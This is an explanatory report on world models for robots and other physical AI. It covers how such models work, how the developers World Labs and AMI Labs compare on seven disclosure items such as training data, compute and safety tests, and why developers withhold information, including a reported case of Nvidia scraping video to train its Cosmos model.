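# World models for physical AI: what developers withhold and how their claims can be assessed

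## What a world model is and what can be disclosed about it

A world model is an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. For example, it can predict how a room will change when someone moves a chair or opens a door. This differs from the language models that run chatbots, which predict how a text continues. Companies build world models for robots, self-driving cars, video games and industrial simulation. Robots and self-driving cars are examples of physical AI, also called embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through a machine.

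*The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford policy brief (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out actions there first. AI researchers began giving machines such models in the 1960s, but for decades these worked only in narrow settings with explicit rules. Goldman (2026) reported in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'* that many current efforts go back to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. That paper proposed that an AI system should learn a simulated version of its environment and practise inside it before acting in the real one.

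A factory buying a robot, or a regulator deciding whether to approve a driverless car, needs to know how far to trust such predictions. Outsiders like these can judge only from the model's outputs and what its developer publishes about it, and many developers publish little.

### Predicting the next state

As a formula, a world model is a learned estimate of

p(next state | state, action),

which is the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and an action. The state is a full description of the environment at one moment, including every object with its position, speed and physical properties. No robot ever has that description. It has observations, such as camera images and readings from touch sensors, and these cover only part of the state. *OpenWorldLib* (2026), a paper that accompanies a shared code library, therefore sets two more formulas beside the main one.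 An observation model, p(observation | state), gives what the sensors would record in a given state, and a reward model scores the result of an action.

Suppose a robot's gripper pushes a cup toward the edge of a table (the numbers here are invented). The cup's centre is 10 cm from the edge, and the cup will tip over once its centre passes the edge. If the gripper pushes the cup 5 cm, a good model puts nearly all the probability on the cup standing with its centre 5 cm from the edge. A 9 cm push is harder to predict, because the cup will fall if it slides more than 1 cm further after the gripper stops. The model might give a 70% probability that the cup stays standing on the table and 30% that it ends up on the floor. How far the cup slides depends on the table's friction and how full the cup is, and a camera at the side shows neither.

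An engineer can compare the two pushes without breaking anything because the model is action-conditioned, meaning its prediction depends on a stated action. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists action-conditioning among the properties that separate a world model from an ordinary predictor. A video generator that takes only a written prompt may produce a good-looking video of a falling cup, but it has no input for a particular motor command.

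To predict further ahead, engineers feed each prediction back into the model as the new present state. The resulting sequence is called a rollout, and errors build up along it. Suppose the cup starts 10 cm from the edge and the gripper pushes it three times. The model predicts that each push will move the cup 3 cm, but the real cup slides 3.5 cm each time. The rollout ends with the cup 1 cm from the edge, while the real cup has travelled 10.5 cm and fallen to the floor.

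### Renderers, simulators and planners

Researchers in computer vision, robotics and video generation use the term "world model" for quite different products. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who created the ImageNet picture database and co-founded World Labs, sorts these products by what they output. Her essay, World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), starts from a loop in which an agent takes an action, the action changes the state of the environment, and the agent receives a new observation that it uses to choose its next action. Each type of product supplies a different part of this loop.

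A renderer outputs observations, which are images or video for people to look at. Given the cup and the push, it produces video of the cup sliding. By Li's definition, Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves through it, is a renderer. The aim is a convincing picture, and Li warns that the buildings in a generated drone shot can look perfect from above but become incoherent when the viewer tries to drive between them.

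A simulator outputs the state itself, such as the cup's shape, its position and how it moves under a given force. People and programs can compute with this output. Engineers already use conventional simulators to train robots and test cars, but specialists have to build each environment, which is slow. A world model instead learns its simulation from data. Zhang and colleagues expect this to make new environments quicker to create, though the scarcity of physical data still limits the approach.

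A planner takes a camera image and a goal, such as the cup standing at the far end of the table, and outputs actions, in this case the commands for pushing the cup there.

The borders are soft enough that Li's own publications do not place every product consistently. Her essay of June 2026 presents Marble, World Labs' generator of 3D scenes, as the company's first move into simulation. A month later Zhang and colleagues, with Li as a co-author, listed Marble as a renderer. Either label is defensible, because Marble outputs two things: Gaussian splats, which are clouds of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle, and collision meshes, which are surfaces that a physics program can use to work out contacts. A buyer who went by the label alone could still end up expecting the wrong thing. (Li also calls the simulator the most consequential of the three types. It is the type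 her own company was moving into, so the ranking deserves some discount.)

### Pixels, 3D scenes and latent states

Li's types describe what a model is for. How the model represents the future is a different choice, so *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) treats function and architecture as separate axes.

Some models predict pixels, generating the next frames of a video, so their results are easy to look at. But the survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that such a model may use its capacity on texture and lighting, which matter little for controlling a gripper. Another survey, *Physical AI* (2026), adds that pixel-level detail increases the computation needed over the predicted steps.

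Other models build an explicit 3D scene, with surfaces and positions in space. This helps with spatial reasoning, since the cup has a definite size and distance from the edge. However, the scene's accuracy is limited by the sensing and reconstruction used to build it, and a model can get the geometry of a table right without being able to predict how a cup moves across it.

In latent prediction, the model compresses what the sensors have recorded into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next list instead of the next picture. With *z* for the latent state and *a* for the action, the formula becomes p(z at the next step | z now, a). The individual numbers don't need to have a meaning that a person could name. AMI Labs, the Paris company that Yann LeCun started after leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, uses this approach. It argues that much of what sensors record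 is unpredictable, so a model does better to ignore such details. For example, nobody can predict the exact ripples on the coffee, and they hardly affect where the cup ends up.

These choices decide how much an outsider can learn from the output alone.

| Output | In the cup example | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Film of the cup sliding | Objects that vanish, change shape or move impossibly | The weight and friction that would explain the motion |
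| 3D scene or physical state | Surfaces and positions of cup and table | Sizes, gaps, and surfaces that cut through each other | Whether the values match the real cup |
| Latent state | A list of numbers | Very little, unless the developer supplies a way to decode it | The predicted position of the cup |
| Actions | Motor commands for the push | Whether the robot completes the task | What outcome the system predicted, if it predicted one |

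An outsider can check more in a 3D file than in a film. According to Li's essay, a scene can look good but have the wrong scale or self-intersecting surfaces, which can then produce nonsensical physics. Someone with the file can take measurements to check for both faults.

### World models and robot policies

A policy is the program that turns a robot's observations into actions. In the cup task, the policy produces the push, and the world model predicts what the push will do. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. Such a policy can be purely reactive, choosing actions without predicting the future. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) excludes reactive policies from its definition of a world model unless a predicted future influences the action or how the policy learns. Li's essay counts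 vision-language-action models as attempts at planners, and therefore as a kind of world model. A company can therefore correctly call its robot's policy a world model in Li's sense even if the policy doesn't meet the survey's definition.

Systems that combine prediction with action are called world action models. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial for roboticists, describes a two-stage version. A video model first generates a picture of the desired future, with the cup in its new place. A separate inverse dynamics model, which works out what action leads from one observation to another, then converts the picture into motor commands. In a joint design, one model generates the future frames and the actions together. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, describes Nvidia's Cosmos 3 as having a forward mode that predicts outcomes from actions, an inverse mode,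 and a policy mode that generates video and action jointly. The same paper covers Fast-WAM, which learns from video during training but does not generate future frames when the robot is running.

A system's design affects how investigators can diagnose a failure, such as a robot dropping a cup. A two-stage system generates a picture of the predicted outcome and then converts it into commands. Investigators can compare that picture with what the robot did to see whether the prediction or the conversion went wrong. They can't make this comparison with a system like Fast-WAM, which doesn't generate a picture while it runs.

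Li calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". LeCun said on a podcast that it "is quickly becoming a buzzword", as quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). He offered a narrower meaning, something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". A generator of drone shots that takes no actions as input doesn't meet that definition, but it is a standard example of what Li calls a renderer. *On the Origin of Species (of World Models)*, an essay by the developer Odyssey, is partly in line with LeCun's meaning, since it describes Odyssey's model as a dynamics model, one that predicts a change given an action. Li, LeCun and Odyssey each have a product or a research programme that fits their preferred meaning. The safest course for an outsider is to ignore the name and ask what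 goes into the model and what comes out.

### The developers and their money

Investors have funded world-model companies despite the disagreement. World Labs raised $230 million in 2024 and a further $1 billion in February 2026 (Singh, 2026, *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding*). The chipmaker AMD then agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*) and had closed the deal by mid-November (Evertiq, 2026, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*). AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, before it was three months old, at a valuation of $3.5 billion excluding the new money (Bloomberg, 2026, *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*). Odyssey, founded by two self-driving-car engineers, raised $310 million at a $1.45 billion valuation (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey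 raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). These four rounds total nearly $2.6 billion. Emulate, a startup founded by former researchers on DeepMind's Genie, was reportedly in talks in September 2026 to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Tencent and Alibaba also develop world models. Among the smaller firms, Decart generates video fast enough to respond to a user's actions, Niantic Spatial models real places from more than 30 billion images and 3D scans, Overworld makes game worlds, and Wayve builds models for self-driving cars.

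### Seven disclosure items

An outsider could learn most of what they want to know about a world model from seven facts, which this report calls the disclosure items. Each one answers a different question about the robot and its cup.

- Architecture is the design of the model, including what it predicts and whether it takes an action as input. It tells an outsider whether the model can distinguish a 5 cm push from a 9 cm push at all.
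- Training data are the recordings from which the model learned. They show whether those recordings included cups sliding off tables, or even the very scenes that the developer later used as a test. For robots the valuable part is action-labelled data, which pair what a machine sensed with the commands it received. Zhang and colleagues call such data the scarcest input, because nobody can scrape them from the web.
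- Compute is the amount of computing that the model needs, for training and in use. It tells an outsider who could afford to reproduce the result, and what it costs to run. Odyssey's co-founder Oliver Cameron has said that each user of its Odyssey 2 model through the programming interface takes up one Nvidia H200 chip, and Goldman puts the price of a chip at up to $40,000.
- Weights are the numbers that training sets inside the model. With them, an outsider can find out whether the developer's results hold up on a repeat, and on cups and tables that the developer did not choose.
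- The test method covers the tasks, the number of trials and the rules for scoring. It shows what a 90% success rate means, which could be nine pushes out of ten on one table or 900 out of 1,000 in many kitchens.
- Intended use is the job for which the developer offers the model, with its operating conditions: the places, tasks, weather, people and objects for which the system is meant to work. It lets an outsider judge whether the tests resemble the job.
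- Safety tests are the developer's attempts to find harmful failures, with the results. They show whether anyone tried the push with boiling water in the cup and a person sitting at the table.

An outsider can sometimes work out one undisclosed item from what the developer has disclosed. Nobody can run published weights without knowing the architecture, so developers usually publish the two together, and an outsider can then estimate the compute needed to run the model. However, an outsider cannot use the weights to list the training recordings or to tell how many failed trials the developer left out of a published success rate.

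## What developers publish and what they withhold

World-model developers are open about some of the seven disclosure items and nearly silent about others. Tencent and the robotics company Physical Intelligence have released models openly, and World Labs has explained the architecture of Atlas, its newest model, in some detail. But it describes Atlas's training data in one phrase, and its launch post includes no compute figure or safety tests. Language-model developers also disclose the least about training data and compute, according to an index that has scored them since 2023.

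### World Labs and AMI Labs, item by item

The table below compares World Labs and AMI Labs on the seven items, using two World Labs launch posts, *Marble* (2025) and *Atlas* (2026), and the AMI Labs home page. "Not found" means that the page at the head of the column has no information on the item. No entry reads "withheld" because neither company says on these pages that it is withholding anything.

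| Item | Atlas, launch post of 1 September 2026 | Marble, launch post of 12 November 2025 | AMI Labs, home page as of 25 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Named and explained; model size not found | Not found | General approach only: action-conditioned latent prediction |
| Training data | "A large diverse corpus"; sources and amount not found | Not found | Not found |
| Compute | Not found | Not found | Not found |
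| Weights | Not found | Not found | Not found; general promise of open source |
| Test method | Two tests described; number of trials and raters not found | Not found | Not found |
| Intended use | Creative work, 3D reconstruction, robot simulation; terms of service not checked | 3D worlds for games, visual effects, design and robotics; terms of service not checked | Broad sectors; no product or customer |
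| Safety tests | Not found | Not found | Not found |

World Labs calls Atlas a "multimodal autoregressive diffusion transformer" and explains each of the four words. Atlas is multimodal because it handles text, images, camera positions and depth maps, which record how far away each point in a picture is. It is autoregressive because it produces one element at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, as a chatbot does with text. Diffusion means it makes a picture by starting from noise and removing the noise in steps. A transformer is the type of network that language models also use. From this description, an engineer could tell which known techniques went into Atlas but could not rebuild it.

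The list of inputs also shows a limit, since it includes camera positions but no motor commands. A user can tell Atlas exactly where to view the cup from, but has no equally exact way to tell it that a gripper pushes the cup 5 cm. World Labs says Atlas "aids in building" simulations of robots that handle objects. Presumably some other component calculates how the cup moves when the gripper touches it. The launch post does not describe that component, which a robot company would need to know about before trusting the result.

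World Labs has written only that it trained Atlas from scratch on "a large diverse corpus of multimodal data". It has not disclosed the amount of data or its sources, so readers can't tell whether the data was recorded in places like kitchens and factories or came mostly from films and video games, or whether any of it came from robots.

The company says almost as little about compute. It trained a series of increasingly large models and reports that each new level of compute brought new capabilities, which it takes as strong evidence that Atlas will keep improving. But it publishes no figures for any of these models, so outsiders can't plot the trend, check how steady it is, or estimate how much compute the next step would require.

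World Labs has disclosed more about its tests. In one, human raters from outside the company compared Atlas with several video generators and judged which followed the intended camera path better. Each trial used a single picture and one to three camera movements. World Labs reports that Atlas received the camera path as exact geometry while the other models received a description in words, and it concedes that better prompts might have helped some of them. It does not report the number of trials or raters, or how it chose the pictures.

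In the second test, the models reconstructed 3D scenes from a few photographs. World Labs names the public datasets it used and says it ran the competing models itself so that all the models faced the same conditions. Outsiders can therefore repeat this test on other models more easily than the first, but they would need World Labs's cooperation to repeat it on Atlas.

Neither test measures how objects move when something pushes them. World Labs shows its robot simulations through examples, such as two large spaces that its staff filmed with a phone and reconstructed from 24 frames each. Buyers get both a description and a test of the camera work, but the launch post only describes the robot work.

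The published material on Atlas is still more informative than that on Marble, whose launch post covers inputs, outputs and uses but not how the model works. World Labs did release Spark, the program that displays Marble's scenes in a browser, as open source, but Spark draws finished scenes and reveals little about the model that generated them. The Marble post does acknowledge that parts of a generated world can break down into visible errors, and that the back of a table may be less crisp than the centre of the room. Such flaws could affect a simulation of, for example, a cup near the back edge of a table.

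### Access to Atlas and the move to AMD

At launch, only selected partners could use Atlas, and World Labs did not name them. The company opened the model to everyone on 12 November 2026, with web tools and a programming interface for developers. A reviewer for the Chinese technology site ifanr used a one-sentence prompt to build a scene of Chongqing, a city of steep hills and staircases (*李飞飞最新世界模型正式开放，我用它一句话造出重庆山城*, 2026). The reviewer also tried planning camera shots and exporting 3D files.

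This kind of access makes up for some of the missing information. An outsider can choose the scenes, repeat a request many times and take measurements in the exported files. With the weights, an outsider could also look inside the model, retrain it for a particular robot and keep a fixed copy. A customer who uses a model through a programming interface depends on the company to say when it has changed, so last month's test results may not apply to today's model.

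World Labs may publish more under its new owner. When it agreed in September to join AMD, World Labs (2026) committed to an open ecosystem that would include "widely accessible open models". AMD already promises on its developer page to release everything behind its generative models, including weights, training settings, datasets and code. One example is Instella-Long, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

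If AMD applied that standard to Atlas, outsiders would get both the weights and the training data, and could work out much of the compute from the settings. But the September announcement does not name Atlas or give a date, and "widely accessible" could describe a model that anyone can use through a paid interface. In mid-November, the World Labs home page offered the web tools and the programming interface but did not mention weights. This is weak evidence about what AMD will do, because it had owned the company for only a few days.

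### AMI Labs' promise of openness

AMI Labs publicly proposes to work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source". It gives no date and does not list what it will release. The company could fulfil this promise by publishing papers and some code while withholding its weights and training data.

A research paper is the best candidate for a first instalment. It came out with its code on 5 October 2026, according to French Tech Journal (2026), a newsletter that follows the company. The researchers stacked several action-conditioned versions of the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), Yann LeCun's design for latent prediction. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below it and passes a subgoal down. In the cup task, an upper level might set the subgoal of getting the gripper behind the cup, and a lower level would find the movements that get it there.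 With three levels, the success rate on Visual AntMaze, a simulated maze task, rose from 18% to 73%.

The code is in an individual's account on the code-sharing site GitHub, so it is unclear whether this counts as AMI's own release. Even if it does, a method that works in a simulated maze is far from ready for the factories and hospitals that AMI names as its markets. AMI was less than a year old at the time, and on this evidence it has at best begun to keep its promise.

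In *AMI's Open-Core for Physical AI*, the investment research firm Sacra predicts that basic models will spread freely, which would push AMI to earn its money by adapting models to each customer's machines and adding safety controls and monitoring. This is only an analyst's guess about a young company, but if it is right, AMI could publish a great deal and still withhold the parts that a hospital's safety officer would most want to examine.

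### Open releases by other developers

Large companies have been releasing world models quickly. In *ChatGPT and Claude?*, Olson (2026) counted new ones from Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent within two weeks in April 2026. The next table lists individual facts that journalists, analysts and researchers have reported about other developers. An item in its last column may well be public, so the table cannot show that any of these companies is secretive.

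| Developer and model | Reported fact | Items not checked on the developer's own pages |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, HY-World 2.0 | Open source (Olson) | All seven, including what the release contains |
| Meta, V-JEPA 2 | Published research, with over 1 million hours of video behind it (Sacra) | All seven |
| Physical Intelligence, π0 | Weights released (Sacra) | All seven |
| Nvidia, Cosmos 3 | Forward, inverse and policy modes (*HWAM*) | All seven |
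| Google DeepMind, Genie 3 | Generates a scene frame by frame as a user moves (Li) | All seven |
| Odyssey, Odyssey 2 | One H200 chip for each user of the interface (Cameron) | All seven |
| Alibaba | Released a world model in April 2026 (Olson) | All seven |
| Figure and Skild AI (robotics); Project Prometheus (Jeff Bezos's AI start-up) | None | All seven |

The open releases show that not all developers work in secret. They also let outsiders test the models themselves. For example, a laboratory that has the weights of π0, a robot policy, can run it on its own robot arm with its own objects and measure how often it succeeds, rather than relying on a success rate that the developer chose to publish.

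The laboratory still has no list of the training recordings. If the robot handles mugs well and knocks over wine glasses, the laboratory can measure the difference but can only guess at the cause. The training recordings may have contained no wine glasses, or they may have contained thousands and the camera has trouble with transparent objects. More recordings of wine glasses would help in the first case but might be a waste of money in the second.

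*OpenWAM*, a world action model from an academic project hosted at Stanford, is an example of fuller disclosure. It lists the datasets used to teach its video predictor about robots, with the number of recordings and hours in each. Together they contain about 3.34 million recordings and 14,640 hours. InternData-A1 supplies just over half of the hours (7,434), followed by AgiBot World Beta (2,976), Open X-Embodiment (1,911) and RoboCOIN (1,307). Four smaller entries make up the rest.

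An outsider can use such a list to search the named collections for a particular object, such as wine glasses, or to design a test that avoids scenes the model has already seen. Because the training relied heavily on one collection, any peculiarity of that collection's robots or rooms could carry over into the model's predictions. The researchers add that this stage of training used video alone, without action labels, so the predictor saw how scenes change but not which motor commands caused the changes.

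Even this list is incomplete. The Stanford project started from Wan2.2-5B, an open video generator that Alibaba had already trained on other video, and the 14,640 hours are only what the project added. Anyone who wants to know everything that shaped the predictor also needs details of Wan2.2-5B's training data, which must come from Alibaba. Many robotics groups build on open video models to save money, so a team can be candid about all of its own work and still be unable to report what the original model's developer left out.

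### Comparison with language-model developers

The sample is larger for language models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its third edition, assessed 13 companies and found a mean score of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored highest, with 95, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

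None of the 13 scores is for a world model. World Labs and AMI Labs are not in the index. Google, Meta and Alibaba are, but Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index's collection of company reports, shows that they were scored on Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and Qwen 3. Alibaba's score of 26 therefore reflects how it documents a language model, not the world model it released the following April.

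The index is more useful for showing what companies tend to withhold even when they release their weights. The five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but their scores varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the mean for all 13 companies. Wan and colleagues found that companies overall were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

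World Labs' launch post for Atlas is vague about data, gives no figure for compute and does not mention overlap with the test datasets. But World Labs discloses more about architecture than several much larger companies do. Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, that earned no points for basic information about the model, meaning its inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture. World Labs has published most of these for Atlas, though not the size.

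Atlas compares badly with language models on published safety tests. Wan and colleagues found that language-model companies tend to publish risk evaluations, though they explain their methods poorly and seldom give enough detail for others to repeat the work. World Labs' launch post contains no risk evaluation. This comparison relies on a single post, and the company may have published safety work elsewhere. Still, a company that offers its model for training robots has at least as much reason to report safety tests as a company that offers a chatbot.

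A developer can also become less open over time. The mean score in the index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the three highest. A buyer who relies on a developer's disclosures should save a copy.

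The index would need some changes to score world models well. For example, one indicator covers the languages in the training data, which matter for a chatbot. For a robot's world model, it would be more useful to know which robots made the recordings, in what kinds of places, and how many recordings include the commands the robot received.

### Products, customers and excluded uses

Developers may explain how a model works without making clear what it is for. AMI Labs lists industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare "and beyond" as uses. When World Labs (2026) announced its $1 billion funding round in February, it gave its purpose as storytelling, creativity, robotics and scientific discovery, also "and beyond". It named six of its investors in the announcement, but no customers.

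Lists like these are too broad to test against. "Healthcare" could mean a wristband that detects when a patient falls, or a machine that lifts the patient back into bed. The wristband does harm mainly when it misses a fall or raises false alarms, while the machine can drop someone. A hospital that knew only the sector could not judge AMI's tests, because it would not know which failures AMI should have tested for.

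World Labs is much more specific about the products it already sells. In November, its home page listed a purpose for each Atlas tool. Viewfinder reconstructs a scene from photographs and plans camera movements through it, Chisel builds a scene from simple shapes, and others change the lighting or turn a scene into meshes for games. The company also publishes case studies of how teams use its software. It is most precise about creative work, where mistakes usually do the least harm. The home page listed no tool specifically for robots, although the Atlas launch post has a section on robot simulation.

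Some smaller developers focus on a single use. Overworld, a start-up in Rhode Island, makes video game worlds that change as a character moves through them. Its founder told Fortune (2026) that no other world model lets a player "just walk through doors". Anyone with a copy of the game and its rivals can quickly check that claim. Causal Labs, which Fortune also mentions, builds models that predict the weather, and their predictions can soon be checked against the actual weather. Google has given one version of its Genie technology a similarly clear purpose. Osawa, in *China’s Response To Google’s Genie*, describes Project Genie as a tool for creating and playing in virtual worlds.

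Fortune observed that the near-term uses of world models are less obvious than those of AI coding tools, so a company that describes its purpose broadly may not have settled on a product yet. An outsider who reads "robotics and beyond" cannot tell whether the company is undecided or is keeping a customer secret.

A list of excluded uses, meaning those for which the developer warns that its model is unsuitable, would help a buyer even when the intended uses are still undecided. World Labs' two launch posts and AMI's home page contain no such list. The closest thing to a warning is in the Marble post, where World Labs describes the model's collision meshes as low-fidelity and intended for "coarse physics simulation".

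That remark matters for the cup. Suppose a factory simulates the table with a collision mesh that puts the table's edge 2 cm too far out (again, the numbers are invented). The cup's centre starts 10 cm from the real edge, so it is 12 cm from the simulated one. An 11 cm push leaves the simulated cup standing with 1 cm to spare, but it tips the real cup over the edge. A 2 cm error might not matter at all for a robot that only has to avoid driving into the table.

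## Why developers withhold information, and what their silence shows

A factory manager who finds no safety tests in a launch post can't tell why they are missing. The developer may have disliked the results, wanted to keep a good method from its rivals, or run no tests at all. Developers rarely give a reason, so outsiders mostly rely on what investors, journalists and policy researchers infer about their motives. The frankest statement from inside a developer comes from leaked messages written by Nvidia managers.

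### Rivals and undecided products

A start-up that announces its plan early gives larger companies time to copy it. Joel Jang, who had worked on Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, recently founded a start-up called Dream Labs. The Information reported that Jang had not made the plans public but had spoken to investors about raising tens of millions of dollars. He may fear imitators, though this is only an inference. Developers do describe their field as a race. Fei-Fei Li wrote about robots that can plan, saying "the entire industry is racing to be the one that gets there first" (Associated Press, *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots*, 2026).

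The field is particularly crowded in China, where about 100 companies claim to work on world models, according to *世界是个什么模型？* ("What Kind of Model Is the World?", 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. A partner at a leading venture capital firm told the site that at most three to five start-ups train one from scratch. Each training run costs roughly 100 million yuan. According to the article, other companies adapt someone else's model or relabel an older business. One company in Suzhou set out in 2024 to turn users' photographs into 3D models. In a June 2026 press release, it called itself a start-up in spatial intelligence and world models.

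Companies like these have a different motive for silence, because a full account of their architecture and training would show that they had not trained a world model. Their investors also don't press them very hard. Huxiu reports that in the first two funding rounds investors look mainly at the founders' backgrounds and give little attention to the technical approach. The partner's count of three to five is rough, because the partner is anonymous and may compete for shares in the same start-ups.

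Some developers have little to say about their product because they haven't chosen one. According to The Sociable, AMI Labs' chief executive, Alex LeBrun, has said explicitly that the company is not building a product for immediate deployment. This may explain why AMI's list of uses is vague, though LeBrun did not say so. Commentators have a similar impression of the whole field. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* says that the general-purpose world-model companies admit they are a long way from making anything essential. *Checking in on World Models*, a newsletter for investors, suggests that commercial use is very limited today. The trade report *From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026) devotes a whole chapter to whether a world-model market exists.

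This explanation fits AMI better than World Labs, which already sells Marble to people who make games and visual effects. It also accounts for only one of the seven disclosure items, the intended use, because a company that has not chosen a product still knows, for example, how much compute it used.

### The value of action-labelled data

A rival with enough money can hire engineers and buy chips, but it has no access to the recordings that another company's robots learn from. Zhang and colleagues list the main kinds as robot trajectories, logs of teleoperation (in which a person controls a robot from a distance) and sensor recordings from vehicle fleets. A company that already has many machines at work collects more of this data with each one it adds, and Zhang and colleagues think its advantage may last.

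*Can world models unlock general purpose robotics*, by the investor Bessemer Venture Partners, estimates that the robotics industry's total data costs will exceed $3 billion within two years. This figure covers everything from plain video to recordings of touch and force.

At least one developer, the start-up General Intuition, reportedly treats its data as a barrier against competitors. Web Directions' *World Models & General Intuition*, a summary of an interview with the company's founder, calls its large collection of video game clips a "data moat" because rivals would find it hard to replicate. This account is second-hand, but it comes closer to stating a motive than anything World Labs or AMI has published about its data.

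The cost of collecting data can explain why a developer doesn't publish a dataset, but it is a much weaker reason for describing the dataset only as "a large diverse corpus". If General Intuition released its clips, a rival could start training on them the next day. If it released only the number of hours and the names of the games, the rival would learn what kind of material works but would still have to collect its own.

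### How developers obtain their footage

A description can also be risky because it shows where the footage came from. Nvidia's case is the best documented. In February 2024 OpenAI announced its video generator Sora, and within days Nvidia had assembled more than a hundred workers to prepare a competing model, internally named Cosmos. Proof News' *Nvidia Scrapes YouTube, Eyes Netflix, Discovery to Train New Video Model* describes the project from leaked emails and messages. Staff downloaded existing collections of scraped videos and scraped more from YouTube themselves, although YouTube's terms of service prohibit this. By May they could collect and prepare 80 years of video a day. They also discussed taking material from Netflix and Discovery, but Proof News found no indication that they did.

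The staff expected YouTube to try to block them. One worker reported getting around the blocks by restarting a virtual machine, a rented computer on Amazon's cloud service. Willison (2024), summarising a separate 404 Media report on the leak, describes the same method as a rotating set of Amazon IP addresses and mentions millions of videos, perhaps hundreds of millions. Willison was not surprised that a company would train on unlicensed material.

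Some Nvidia employees asked about permission. When one asked whether the lawyers had approved the YouTube downloads, Ming-Yu Liu, a vice president of research, replied that it was an executive decision and added, "We have an umbrella approval for all of the data." Nvidia told Proof News that its work fully complied with copyright law. It argued that copyright protects particular expressions but not facts or ideas, and that fair use covers transformative purposes such as training a model. For other projects, the company had licensing agreements with the picture libraries Shutterstock and Getty.

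The leak also includes a manager's reason for silence. After an employee circulated articles about Hollywood's fears of losing jobs to AI, Liu replied that the work would lead to no publications and added, "Given we are not publishing anything, there will be no negative sentiment." Liu was writing about public anger and did not mention lawsuits, but it is easy to infer that a published list of sources would also help copyright holders decide whom to sue.

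*Checking in on World Models* notes that Nvidia now offers Cosmos as an open model. A company can thus have a strong motive to hide where its videos came from and an equally strong motive to give the model away.

Video game players are another source of footage. General Intuition's action-labelled clips come from Medal, a service where players share recordings of their games. Niantic Spatial's images and scans also came largely from players. Goldman traces them to years of Pokémon Go activity and to Scaniverse, the company's scanning app. Neither company had to scrape a rival's website. But a person who scans a fountain for a game may not expect the scan to help train a robot. An outsider would need to see the terms that applied on the day of the scan to know what that person agreed to.

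A company with its own fleet of cars has fewer problems with data ownership, because its vehicles produce action-labelled data during normal operation. Waymo, the robotaxi company, adapted a version of Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate rare driving scenes, presumably using its own recordings. Waymo also releases some driving data. The main difficulty for a fleet owner is privacy, since pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to be recorded.

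Bessemer Venture Partners reports that companies are racing to collect egocentric video of manual tasks, filmed from the point of view of the person doing them. They are also building hand-held grippers and gloves that measure force. A company that pays workers to wear the cameras can settle in a contract who owns the video, but a worker can't sign away the consent of family members who walk through the kitchen during filming. Some businesses that use robots share their teleoperation recordings with a developer in exchange for better models instead of money.

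### Privacy and customers' secrets

Developers have good reason not to publish raw footage of homes and workplaces. Zhang and colleagues warn that a system trained on such material could infer people's routines, relationships or health-related behaviour, even if nobody had labelled any of these. They recommend that developers who have validated a simulator keep raw sensor data only for validation and delete what they don't need. A developer that followed this advice would have less to show an investigator after an accident, so it would need to write down what the recordings contained before deleting them.

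Privacy does not justify withholding the number of hours of footage, the countries where it was filmed, or whether the people in it agreed to be filmed, because a developer can publish these facts without showing the inside of anyone's home.

The evidence that customers demand confidentiality is only indirect. Zhang and colleagues explain that the most useful simulator for a particular machine is often the vendor's own, because it depends on proprietary details such as the sensors, operating data and known failure modes. A factory might object if its supplier published such details about a machine on its production line. Military customers have more to keep secret, including the points at which control passes between a person and a machine. According to Goldman, Odyssey's co-founder Oliver Cameron has named defence as one possible use of world models, but this does not show that an army has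 asked Odyssey for confidentiality.

A confidentiality agreement can explain why a developer doesn't name a customer, but not why it omits the number of trials in a test it ran on its own pictures.

### Reasons to publish

Publishing also has advantages, which helps explain the open releases by Tencent and Physical Intelligence. One advantage is in recruitment. Researchers build their reputations on published work, so a laboratory that lets them publish can presumably hire them more easily. On its home page, AMI Labs promises open publications and open source immediately before inviting readers to join the company. AMI does not say that the promise is meant to attract recruits, and this motive is inferred from the order of the page.

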